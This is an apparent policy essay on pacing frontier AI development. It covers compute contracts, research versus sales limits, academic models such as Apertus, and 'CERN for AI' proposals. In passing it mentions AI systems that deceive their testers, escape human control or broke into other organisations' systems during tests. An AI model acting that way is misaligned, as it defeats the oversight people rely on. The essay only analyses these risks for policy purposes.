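A company that lost its customers would keep receiving chips for some time. Anthropic gets most of its compute through multiyear contracts that it signs well before using the chips. Asianet Newsable puts Anthropic's noncancelable cloud agreements at roughly $450 billion over the next seven to ten years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* points out that such contracts can require payment even for capacity the company leaves idle, while about 80% of its revenue depends on how much customers use. If sales fell, Anthropic would be paying for chips its customers no longer needed, and research would be the obvious use for them.

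It could also afford to do this for a while. At the end of June 2026 it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Compute cost it $8.9 billion in the previous six months, and if that doubled in each of the next three half-years, those 18 months would cost about $125 billion. So the company could have paid for 18 months of rapidly growing compute with no revenue, provided it ignored salaries and every other cost. No sensible board would plan to do this. But the final stretch in Gan's scenario also lasts 18 months, so a ban on sales at the start of that stretch might have little effect on funding before the stretch ended.

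A ban several years earlier would slow research much more, because the company could not order so many chips. The chips might still be made, and a developer with money from another source, such as Google or a government, could buy the ones its rivals could no longer afford. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

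The form of the limit also matters, because an industry-wide limit on the quantity sold might free many chips for research while costing the industry little money. Developers charge many customers by the token, a small piece of text. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, which means that a 1% price rise reduces the number sold by slightly more than 1%. If the elasticity were 1.1, companies that together sold 20% fewer tokens could charge about 22% more for each one and lose only about 2% of their revenue. But demand probably responds more strongly over longer periods, and a company that raised its prices alone would lose customers to its rivals.

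### Limiting research and leaving sales alone

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, proposed restricting research directly in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, a week after the employees' letter on pacing development. As Gan summarises it, the plan would limit research models and monthly risk, and set one minimum share of compute for customers and another for safety research that outsiders can inspect.

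The August proposal concerns only American regulation and is not the "Plan A" that Semafor mentioned. It begins by describing *AI 2040: Plan A*, written by the same group, as an earlier plan for an international effort, which fits Semafor's description.

An advantage of limiting research rather than sales is that the public keeps the models it has and companies keep the income they need to honour their contracts. In Gan's model, a lab that moves half of its research compute to customers reaches the same point about four months later. But customers who get more compute may also pay more, and the lab could spend the money on chips. If that increased its total compute by half, the delay would shrink to less than two months. A rule that capped the amount of research compute, rather than its share of the total, would prevent the extra chips from shortening the delay.

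Any such rule also needs a way to tell the uses apart. Cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but not all inference serves customers. A company's own AI agents also use inference when they write code for the next model, so a regulator would have to check who was using the model and for what. Safety research is even harder to separate from capability research, because some of it also makes models more capable.

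A lab could also move chips from serving customers to safety research. Gan calculates that if capability research keeps its 50% share, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, without delaying new models. Doing more of the safety work early, when the knowledge can protect everything that follows, lowers the chance to 51%. In a version of the calculation where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, early safety work lowers it to 14%.

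If capability research gets the chips instead, the lab in the worked example arrives 2.2 months sooner. At the value a month of delay has in Gan's model, this would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 79%. A law that only reduced sales would let the company decide where the chips go. To get the benefit Gan describes, the law would also have to cap capability research.

Gan then asks whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will free up once development is complete. If customers could use all of those chips at once, they would lose less in his baseline by giving up compute now. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too.

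In Gan's model, once research uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute, it is always better to take compute for safety work from research than from serving customers. Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in early 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety work there should come out of capability research. This conclusion is uncertain because the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share may be below 64%. His model also ignores revenue and includes only one lab, so customers can't switch to a competitor. Still, it suggests that critics who want companies to sell less may be trying to cut the wrong part of the compute budget.

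### When the models stay inside the company

Selling less would not reduce a developer's own use of its models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. A company that withdrew from the market could keep using its models internally, with more chips than before.

Outsiders would then know less about what the models could do. Customers, academics, journalists and competitors try out models that are for sale, and some publish the faults they find. Only the developer's staff and any testers it invites examine a model kept in-house. Rules that apply at release, such as the tests Hassabis proposes, would not cover it. Keeping a model off the market doesn't prevent accidents either, since the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests.

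Public data on companies' internal use of AI is still poor. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety, but based this on best-effort labels for a single week. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that frontier companies publish how far they have automated their research and what risks this brings, so that outside experts can follow the trend and governments can respond. Such disclosure would help under any policy on sales, but it would matter most if fewer people could use the models themselves.

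Withholding a model prevents criminals from misusing it unless they steal it, and prevents rivals from training their own systems on its answers. For a model with dangerous hacking skills, these advantages may outweigh the loss of outside scrutiny. Restricted release, which Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview, keeps some of this protection while still letting a limited number of outsiders find faults.

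### The case for gradual release

Hassabis's points about faults that only users find, and about adapting in small steps, are reasons to prefer steady releases to a long gap followed by a very capable system. Schools, employers and legislators can't prepare for abilities they have never seen. Deployment may also help safety researchers. Gan assumes that half of what a lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and he gives studying deployed models as an example.

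The case for gradual release is stronger for some harms than for others. If a chatbot gives bad advice, the company can correct it for later customers, but nobody can learn from a system that permanently escapes human control. Each release also shows competitors what is possible, as OpenAI's o1 did for DeepSeek, so releasing models gradually to help society adapt may leave it less time to do so. Small steps also help less if they come every few weeks.

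Economists disagree about whether the need to learn about a technology is a reason to adopt it slowly or quickly. Gan cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, so it should adopt the technology gradually. In a model by Joshua Gans, people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Both can apply to AI. Use reveals common faults, but a better understanding of rare and irreversible failures has to come mostly from research before they happen.

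Supporting gradual release therefore doesn't require supporting fast research. A developer could train new models slowly and still release each improvement, and limiting research but not sales would have roughly that effect. If only sales were limited, developers could progress quickly in private, and the public would see a large jump whenever a model came out.

### Could a mandatory delay make models worse?

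Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, claims that forcing companies to wait before release would lower the quality of their AI systems. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete. In its model, two firms each choose when to release an AI system. Systems improve with development time, at a diminishing rate, and better systems do less harm. The first firm to release wins the larger share of the market.

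In Qi's numerical example, the first firm gets 70% of the market. Competition brings the release forward to time 0.38, on an arbitrary scale where 2.64 would be best for society. Qi then adds a compulsory wait between a firm's announcement that its system is finished and the system's release. The firm can't change the system during the wait, just as drug companies can't change a medicine while a regulator reviews it. Qi argues that firms would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait. With a wait of 0.19, the release would still come at 0.38, but the system would get only half the development time. Under the example's quality formula, 1 − e^(−t), its quality would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

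This conclusion does not seem to follow from the model. A wait that applies to both firms delays all their profits by the same length of time, whenever they announce. It therefore multiplies every payoff by the same discount factor and doesn't change when the firms choose to announce. They should still announce at 0.38, when they would otherwise have released, and their systems should reach customers later at the same quality. Qi's result would require some further reason for firms to keep to the old release date.

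By Qi's own account, the result no longer holds if firms can keep improving a system during the wait, because quality then rises. The preprint also assumes that a better system is always safer. That is reasonable for a chatbot that makes mistakes, but Gan and the AI Futures Project worry about systems that become more dangerous as they become more capable. For such systems, extra development time before release could increase the danger unless the company spent it on safety.

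Qi's point about competition and cautious release is more persuasive. A firm that is unsure how much harm its system might do can first run a trial with a few users and learn from the result. The trial is more useful when the firm is more uncertain. But the firm has a strong reason to shorten it if it expects whichever company releases to the general public first to capture the market.

Qi prefers a minimum standard to a fixed wait because a firm can keep working on its system until it passes. A standard removes the advantage of releasing an unfinished product early, but it requires a test that reliably separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and such testing has become harder.

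## Could universities take the lead if companies stepped back?

Universities led AI research for most of its history, but *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) concluded that no university could build a system to match the industry's best. The brief credits academics with nearly all of the field's core technologies. One example is AlexNet, the University of Toronto's 2012 image classifier, which helped to start the present boom. Until 2014, universities also produced more notable AI models each year than companies did.

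### How universities lost the lead

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, selected for advances in performance, historical importance or frequent citation. In 2023 companies produced 51 of them and universities 15. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts 87 from companies, five from companies and universities working together, two from other bodies and one from a university alone. Epoch chooses the models by hand and keeps adding to the list, so the two years are not strictly comparable. The list also misses much of what academics contribute, such as datasets and training methods, but nobody disputes that the production of notable models has shifted towards companies.

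Cost explains much of it. According to Klyman and colleagues, Google spent less than $1,000 on computing for its first transformer in 2017 and almost $200 million on Gemini Ultra in 2023, which may be enough to run a whole university for a year. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the newest models. If the cost of the largest training runs has kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, as in the earlier estimate for the period since 2016, one would cost about $2.8 billion in 2026.

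The gap in chips is just as wide. In 2024, Princeton announced it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100s, then the best AI chip on the market. The same week, Meta announced it would buy 350,000. An academic with access to such chips typically had between one and eight. By Stanford HAI's count, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

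Researchers moved to companies for their chips and higher pay. In 2011 people with new doctorates in AI were equally likely to go into industry or academia, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry. Klyman and colleagues put the pay of the average American computer science professor at $113,000 a year and that of a research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a reported offer from Meta to one researcher of $250 million over four years, enough to pay about 550 average professors for the same period.

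The flow of AI researchers from universities to industry may have started to reverse. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took academic jobs. But a first job at a university is a poor predictor of where someone will work a few years later. Schneier and Sanders cite a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as researchers with average citations ten years into theirs.

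### What a public supercomputer can train

Apertus is the best test of what universities can do now. ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released this family of language models in September 2025. A core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors built the models (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The larger of the two has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It learned from 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English.

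Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano, has 10,752 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, and the team used up to 4,096 of them. The computer was new to this kind of work, and engineers had to fix a faulty chip driver, slow file storage and an operating system bug that crashed whole machines. With those problems solved, the team estimates it could repeat the run in about 90 days. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, using 4,096 of them for 90 days would cost about $18 million, less than a tenth of the bill for Gemini Ultra.

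Training Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. If the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4 onwards, they would have reached about 10²⁷ operations by September 2025, more than 150 times as many as Apertus used. This is an extrapolation, and the true multiple may well be lower, but Apertus would be near the frontier only if the estimate were too high by a very large factor.

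If the Swiss had given all of Alps to one model for a full year, and the chips had worked as efficiently as before, the model would have received 7 × 10²⁵ operations, about ten times as many as Apertus. That is more than Gemini Ultra used in 2023, but only about a fifteenth of the extrapolated frontier. All other scientific work that depends on Alps would have had to stop for that year.

The team compared Apertus with other models whose weights, the learned parameters, anyone can download:

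| Model | Developer | General knowledge | General knowledge, many languages | Common sense, many languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 69.6% | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 77.9% | 61.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 87.5% | 77.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 86.6% | 77.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 79.1% | 64.0% | 40.4% |

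Apertus leads the last column, and it scored highest of all the models compared on another multilingual reasoning test. On general knowledge it trails Meta's model by 18 points, and an Alibaba model with about a ninth of its parameters beats it by almost 10 points. Its Swiss developers also accepted limits on their data that many companies do not. They left out any website whose owner had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if the owner asked after the text had been gathered. So the scores reflect a choice about what to build as well as a shortage of chips.

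When CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 of Apertus in July, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". He wants organisations to have a model they can inspect and trust. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

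For version 1.5, the team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). The new version accepts images and can reason before answering, an ability OpenAI's o1 had almost two years earlier. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks keep it from being competitive.

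Version 2.0 is due in 2027 and will concentrate on programming, mathematics and acting as an agent, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Frontier companies are pursuing the same abilities. Assodigitale's *Apertus resta un modello di ricerca* (2026), which summarises a report by the Italian news site Linkiesta, gives a planned size of 500 to 700 billion parameters, only some of which will be used for any one token. Schlag told Linkiesta that the available hardware could not train anything larger, even though Apertus is one of the best-equipped academic projects in the world.

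Other public computers would raise that limit only slightly. JUPITER in Germany, which the European Union's EuroHPC programme helped fund, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 chips of the same kind as Alps. Together, the two machines have about 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI had 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, which amounts to roughly two million chips, nearly 60 times as many as the two machines combined. Both machines also serve researchers in many other fields, which at Alps include astrophysics, biology and materials science.

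In 2024, the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to shared computers and data. Klyman and colleagues called it an excellent start that needed proper funding. They also cited a national commission's proposal for $32 billion a year of federal spending on non-military AI. That would transform academic AI research, which received only $1.5 billion from American agencies in 2021. But $32 billion is about a twentieth of the $650 billion that Schneier and Sanders say four technology companies were expected to spend in 2026.

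### Who would inherit the chips and the staff

If one frontier developer stopped work, the chips it used would probably go to another developer. If Anthropic gave up its cloud contracts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use the chips for their own AI research or rent them to another developer. A university could not outbid the cloud companies or the other developer. Google owns its data centres, so it could withdraw from frontier AI and still sell the capacity to the remaining developers.

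The staff would also have plenty of offers. Schneier and Sanders note that technology firms already spend billions to hire leading people away from start-ups without buying the companies. Those people know how to train a frontier model, which outsiders increasingly cannot learn from publications. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, and only four had fully open code. A professor who wanted to continue a departing company's work would have to compete for its engineers with rivals who could pay several times as much.

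If a single company stepped back, the company just behind it would most likely take the lead. Even if several American companies withdrew together, the remaining companies would still be far ahead of any university.

A ban on commercial frontier development throughout the United States would be a much bigger change. The chips would still be there, in a country with more than ten times as many data centres as any other, and the data centres' owners would be looking for tenants. Thousands of experienced researchers would also need work. A public laboratory could rent compute and hire staff on a scale that no academic project can approach today. But only the federal government could pay for it, so the government would decide who ran the laboratory and what it was for. Universities might supply many of the staff without leading the project.

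An American ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue. They produced 30 of 2025's notable models, compared with 50 from the United States and two from Europe. They are about seven months behind on average, so at their present pace they would pass a halted American industry within a year. They might not keep up that pace without a leader to copy, and today's gap doesn't measure how long they would take to find the next advance themselves. Many of them publish their models' weights, so the best models available to a university after the ban could well be Chinese.

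National governments would also have more reason to build their own models. At a Zurich conference, Schlag defended Apertus partly by arguing that Switzerland cannot count on access to foreign AI. Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking access to Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls. If American companies stopped selling their models altogether, every country that relied on them would lose access at once. Some would accept a weaker open model, but others would probably start or expand national projects for security and independence, and those projects would compete for the same chips and people.

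Public science would still face a stronger competitor unless all the main AI powers accepted a ban. Even then, whatever replaced the companies might not look much like a university. Klyman and colleagues include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, in their list of government-backed institutions that have advanced science.

### If the frontier itself slowed down

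Supporters of university-led AI development can reply that these comparisons use the wrong target. Apertus looks weak because companies make their largest training runs about five times larger every year. If companies stopped doing that, universities would only have to catch up with a frontier that stood still or moved slowly.

How quickly academics could catch up depends on how much the frontier slows. The extrapolated gap in training compute was about 170-fold in September 2025. If the compute behind the largest academic model grew 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world's total capacity has grown, academics would close that gap in a little over four years if the frontier stopped completely. They would need about ten years if frontier training compute doubled every year, and they would fall further behind if it kept growing fivefold a year. The assumption about academic growth is generous,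 because commercial demand has driven the growth in world capacity and a slowdown would weaken that demand. Still, a delay of ten or twenty years, like the one Hassabis says he would have liked, would be long enough for public science to catch up if governments paid for it.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to quality. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The two models may still differ in ways these tests don't measure, and it is easier to reach a level that someone else has already shown to be possible. But the example suggests that a well-run public project could achieve more than its share of the world's chips implies.

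The pay gap would narrow too. Professors leave because companies can offer them three times as much, and companies can do that because they expect frontier AI to be worth a fortune. Without that expectation, most of those offers would disappear. Researchers also value being able to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industrial research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than jobs that forbid it. This helps universities, but it is far too little to make up for today's pay gap, with university salaries about two thirds lower than company salaries.

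If something else has already slowed the companies down, these points support the claim that academia could lead. The argument for removing commerce relies on the end of commercial development to slow them. If commercial development ends for only some developers, the others keep advancing the frontier and the academics never catch up.

In a more modest version of the defence, universities lead in safety and basic science and leave the largest models to others, which does not require frontier development to slow down. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) proposes research centres on several continents that would share staff, data and computers, because small academic groups cannot train large models alone. HAI's directors also want universities to take over the open publication that companies have been giving up. They note that DeepMind now holds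 some papers back for six months.

Apertus shows what such work can contribute. Companies worry that models will repeat copyrighted or private text word for word, so the Swiss team trained theirs with a method that hides some of the words from the learning process. They tested the model on passages it had seen up to 128 times and found that the method had largely prevented memorisation. Because the team published the data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training, other scientists can repeat the experiment, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-5.

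Universities would find it harder to lead in safety on the dangers that worry Hassabis. An AI system that deceives its testers or designs its own successor may have to be far more capable than Apertus, and a safeguard that works on a weak model can fail on a strong one. University researchers could study such behaviour properly only if companies gave them deep access to frontier models, or if a public project built one. They would also learn less from ordinary use. Blick reports that open models lack the everyday feedback that large companies collect in bulk. It adds that the Apertus team has begun to get some from people who use the Swiss company Proton's assistant and agree to share their chats.

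Openness would become risky if universities did reach the frontier. Publishing every part of Apertus endangers few people, because stronger models are already free to download. The team manually tested whether it would help with weapons and other serious misuse, and found nothing that justified delaying the release. Releasing the world's most capable model the same way would let any government or criminal group download a copy that nobody could recall. A university consortium with such a model would have to keep its weights secret and screen its staff, and would lose much of its appeal as an alternative to a company.

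## What would a "CERN for AI" be, and could it replace a commercial race?

CERN is the usual example of public science on a scale that no university could manage alone. Twelve European countries founded it by treaty in 1954, when many of their best scientists were leaving for the United States. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success to how it was set up. The treaty secures long-term funding, so projects can last for decades regardless of national elections. Each member country appoints a scientist and a political representative to the governing council, and no company or single country can direct the laboratory. Researchers come from all over Europe to use the shared machines and later take what they have learned back to their own universities and companies.

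CERN also has almost nothing to sell. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. When Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there, CERN gave the software away. Hoos and Irgens add that CERN takes only public money, to protect its decisions from private interests. Its next particle collider may be an exception. In December 2025, CERN announced that private donors had pledged €860 million towards it, but these donors are individuals and charitable foundations who don't expect a profit.

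CERN's model would be hard to copy for frontier AI. No company was building a rival collider when CERN opened, but a public AI project would have to compete with companies that already have chips, staff and customers. CERN can publish its measurements because they endanger nobody, whereas publishing a frontier model could endanger people. CERN's machines also stay useful for a long time. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, and its current upgrade should finish around 2030. An AI laboratory that kept its chips that long would fall far behind.

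### One name for several projects

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made an early call for such a project in 2017. *CERN for AI*, an overview of the idea, opens with a passage in which he looks "with envy" at physicists and their huge international collaboration. His complaint then was about resources for science. The CLAIRE network, since renamed CAIRNE, has promoted a European version since 2018, according to CLAIRE's own *CERN for AI*. By 2021, the head of the German AI Association had called for a European CERN for AI out of concern about dependence on American models, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. After ChatGPT's release, safety became another reason. In October 2023, Marcus welcomed the interest in a "CERN for AI Safety" because he thought no existing method could make language models behave reliably.

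The name "CERN for AI" now covers all of these aims. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name, and found that they describe very different things. They fall roughly into four groups, based on what the institution would do.

Some proposals would give academics and smaller companies access to shared computers. This would have little effect on the commercial race, because the users would mostly work on things the frontier developers neglect.

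Others would create an international safety laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) treats this "AI Safety Project" as separate from a body that would build frontier models. It warns that the laboratory might not get enough access to companies' models to study them properly, and that moving safety researchers out of the companies with the most capable models might be a mistake. The laboratory may still get access, since Chatham House notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and OpenAI have joined calls for a coordinated international effort on safety. A safety laboratory could make the race less dangerous, but it would have no power to slow the race down.

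A third group would build a competitor to the American companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle-ranking countries, which it calls "bridge powers", develop advanced AI together. It predicts that valuable industries will want AI they can control and rely on, and it cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. Public AI (2025) calls its plan for a multilateral laboratory an "Airbus for AI". Airbus is the more accurate comparison for this group, because European governments backed it to compete with American aircraft makers and it has always had a product to sell.

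Only the last group, a single joint builder of frontier models, comes close to what Hassabis has in mind, because the leading developers would work inside the project instead of competing with it.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the proposals into five concepts. It suggests using Porter's five forces, a method from business strategy, to assess which would be most valuable and what the obstacles are. The method considers the pressure an organisation faces from existing rivals, newcomers, suppliers, customers and substitutes. A public developer that competed with the companies would face strong pressure from nearly all of these. It would buy chips from very few suppliers, its rivals would improve their models every few weeks, and its users could switch to another company or download an open model for free. A safety laboratory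 would have fewer rivals but would depend on a handful of companies for the models it studied.

RAND's method treats the project as an organisation that has to survive among others. That suits the first three groups better than the fourth, the joint builder, which is meant to change the market itself. Three detailed designs show how far each would go towards changing the market.

### A European laboratory that joins the market

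The most developed European design is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It describes a public institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would study how models work and how to make them reliable, scale up promising methods into large systems, develop applications and improve hardware. Universities and companies would do some of the research, under programme directors with a lot of freedom over their budgets. In-house teams would do the work that needs tight security or close collaboration.

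Member countries would have the final say through a board of their representatives. Two independent boards of experts would advise them, one on whether the work still served the institution's mission and the other on scaling up and deploying models. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology.

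The design departs from CERN most clearly in how it would deal with companies. Industry would pay for part of the work, and the institution would also earn money by licensing its technology and renting out computers. The Centre for Future Generations wants the institution to screen private funders rigorously before accepting their money, and to let companies build on its basic research. In a later piece, the Centre says the institution could sell its applied research more directly and train large models like those already on the market. Its legal form would also differ. Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking, a partnership that the EU can set up under its existing treaties, because it would let the institution act like a start-up while remaining accountable to the public. In December 2025, CAIRNE instead proposed a centre with its own treaty, according to CESAER's *Europe needs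 a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*.

This plan would add a competitor to the race, partly by design. Petropoulos and colleagues want Europe to have a thriving AI industry and worry that it will otherwise miss the economic benefits, as it largely did with the internet. Gan's model gives a rough idea of the effect on rivals. If a fourth equal lab joins the three and the prize is still worth three times a lab's basic value, the hurdle for accepting another month of delay rises from 8.3% to 10.6%, so each lab is less willing to wait.

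A European newcomer would probably start well behind the others, so it would put less pressure on them than a fourth equal lab would. Its reliability research might also make everyone's models safer, if it published its methods and they worked on models stronger than its own. Those are good reasons to fund it, but neither would slow the companies down.

In the comments on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about the European economy, a reader who claims to have co-written an earlier proposal for a CERN for AI no longer supports a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier. Another reader fears that a state-backed developer would hurt Mistral, the French AI company, and then collapse. These are only website comments, but the second raises a real difficulty. A public laboratory with products to sell would compete with Mistral for European customers and engineers, and might weaken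 Mistral long before threatening OpenAI.

### An American-led partnership with control over chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield proposes a four-part plan that could eventually bring the leading companies into one project. First, each country would regulate its own frontier developers. A company planning a very large training run would have to tell its government, assess the risks and, in time, get permission. Second, an international agency would check that national rules were adequate and that countries enforced them. Third, a Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together with the companies, at sites with extensive security.

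Access to chips would persuade countries and companies to take part. Belfield points out that many steps in making an AI chip depend on only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the sensitive products that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government could therefore stop a company that refused oversight from getting enough chips for a frontier model, and the allies could do the same to a country.

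Belfield also expects cost to push developers to work together. He thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, is possible by 2030. It would need about as much power as a city of a million people and the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's present capacity in the same range. Only the richest companies and states could pay for such a run. He argues that a joint project would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single government.

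The partnership would start with a pilot project, increase its investment if the pilot went well, take in the remaining frontier projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. During the pilot, it would be one more competitor. Once it had taken in the other projects, American and allied companies would no longer race each other to train the best model, but they could still compete to sell products based on it.

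The rivalry with China would continue until the last stage. If the partnership and one Chinese project were equally advanced and all other developers had dropped out, the hurdle in Gan's model would be 5.0% a month. That is well below the 8.3% for three companies but still 20 times as high as under a common rule. The hurdle would be lower if the partnership were far ahead, because a rival with little chance of winning puts less pressure on the leader. But governments might race harder than companies once the contest was openly between two blocs of states.

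Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios depend on AI progress continuing to need ever more compute, concentrated in a few places. The scenarios would be much less persuasive if better algorithms made powerful models cheap, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. China could also get around the chip controls by making its own advanced chips, which it is trying to do. Belfield thinks these institutions may take years or decades to build, while Hassabis expects AGI around 2030, so a partnership that took until 2040 to absorb the companies might arrive after the race was over.

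### One project that the leading companies join

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes the most complete merger of the three. Brundage was head of policy research at OpenAI before he left the company. He wants companies and countries to pool their work in one civilian project that becomes the world's leading developer, and he divides the work into four steps:

1. Design and build chips and data centres so secure that even a well-resourced state could not steal a model.
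2. Speed up safety research and agree on a plan for making AI more capable without losing control of it.
3. Combine computers, staff and secret methods to take AI far beyond human abilities.
4. Give the world access to the results, often through weaker versions of the main model.

The order matters because combining everyone's best methods before securing the data centres would let thieves steal them all from one place. Pooling the safety work would also bring together experts who now work for competitors. In the second step, for example, each company's specialists would look for dangerous faults in the other companies' models, which they can usually do now only after a competitor has released a product.

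Brundage's main argument for merging is that a project far ahead of everyone else has time to stop when it finds a problem. In Gan's model, a single developer with no rivals has a hurdle of only 0.25% a month, the same as under a common rule. This is the case in which a joint project would end the race, and the one Hassabis imagines.

The companies could hand over their resources in stages. One company might commit 1% of its compute to the project, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. The companies could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have made them. These approaches would suit an assurance game, where the companies mainly need to trust each other, because none would have to take a large risk by going first. They would work less well in a prisoners' dilemma, where each company could gain by contributing a little and keeping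 its best people and methods.

Brundage would like the United States to lead from the start. Its closest intelligence partners would join early, as would Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, since several of these countries are essential for security or for making chips. He also wants some form of partnership with the EU. He thinks the project cannot postpone the question of China for long and that China might join if the first step were open enough for others to trust. Because any single project would concentrate a great deal of power, he would separate control of the project from its location. Important decisions would need approval from many governments and other groups, and randomly chosen members of the public might make some of them. The voting rules would have to prevent a country from delaying the joint project while its own secret project caught up.

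The plan has two weaknesses as a way to replace the commercial race. First, it does not require companies to stop improving their models during the first two steps, so the race would continue while the project was still preparing. Second, Brundage expects AI to advance faster in the third step. Each company has only a minority of the world's relevant compute, and companies often surprise one another with new methods, so combining their resources should produce a more capable system than any of them could build alone. A merged project could go slowly, but whether it did would depend on the people in charge and on how impatient their governments were.

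Brundage also deliberately leaves open the question of commercialisation, which he calls key. The answer would determine how much commercial incentive remained. If each company could sell products in proportion to what it had contributed, the companies might compete hard inside the project over whose model to scale up. They would have little financial reason to join if the results were free to everyone, though he suggests other reasons, such as prestige, public money and the fear that a worried government might otherwise nationalise them.

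Brundage accepts that his idea resembles the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. He sees two differences that might help. AI began in private companies instead of military programmes, so the first people to persuade are different. The machines for making advanced chips are also harder to copy than the means of making a nuclear weapon, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the most important ones. Both points are reasonable, although the first has weakened as governments have come to see AI as a matter of national security.

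### What Europe is actually building

The European Commission has used the name for something much closer to shared infrastructure. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. She called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025).

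Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* (in Vietnamese) describes the European Commission's July 2026 call for bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, on terms very different from CERN's. The EU and national governments would provide at most €10 billion, and private investors at least €20 billion. The investors must also pay all the running costs and show that they can support themselves by selling commercial services. In return for their money, the EU and participating countries get a share of the computing time, which they can pass on to public projects and laboratories. Construction should begin in early 2027, and the first sites should open in mid-2028.

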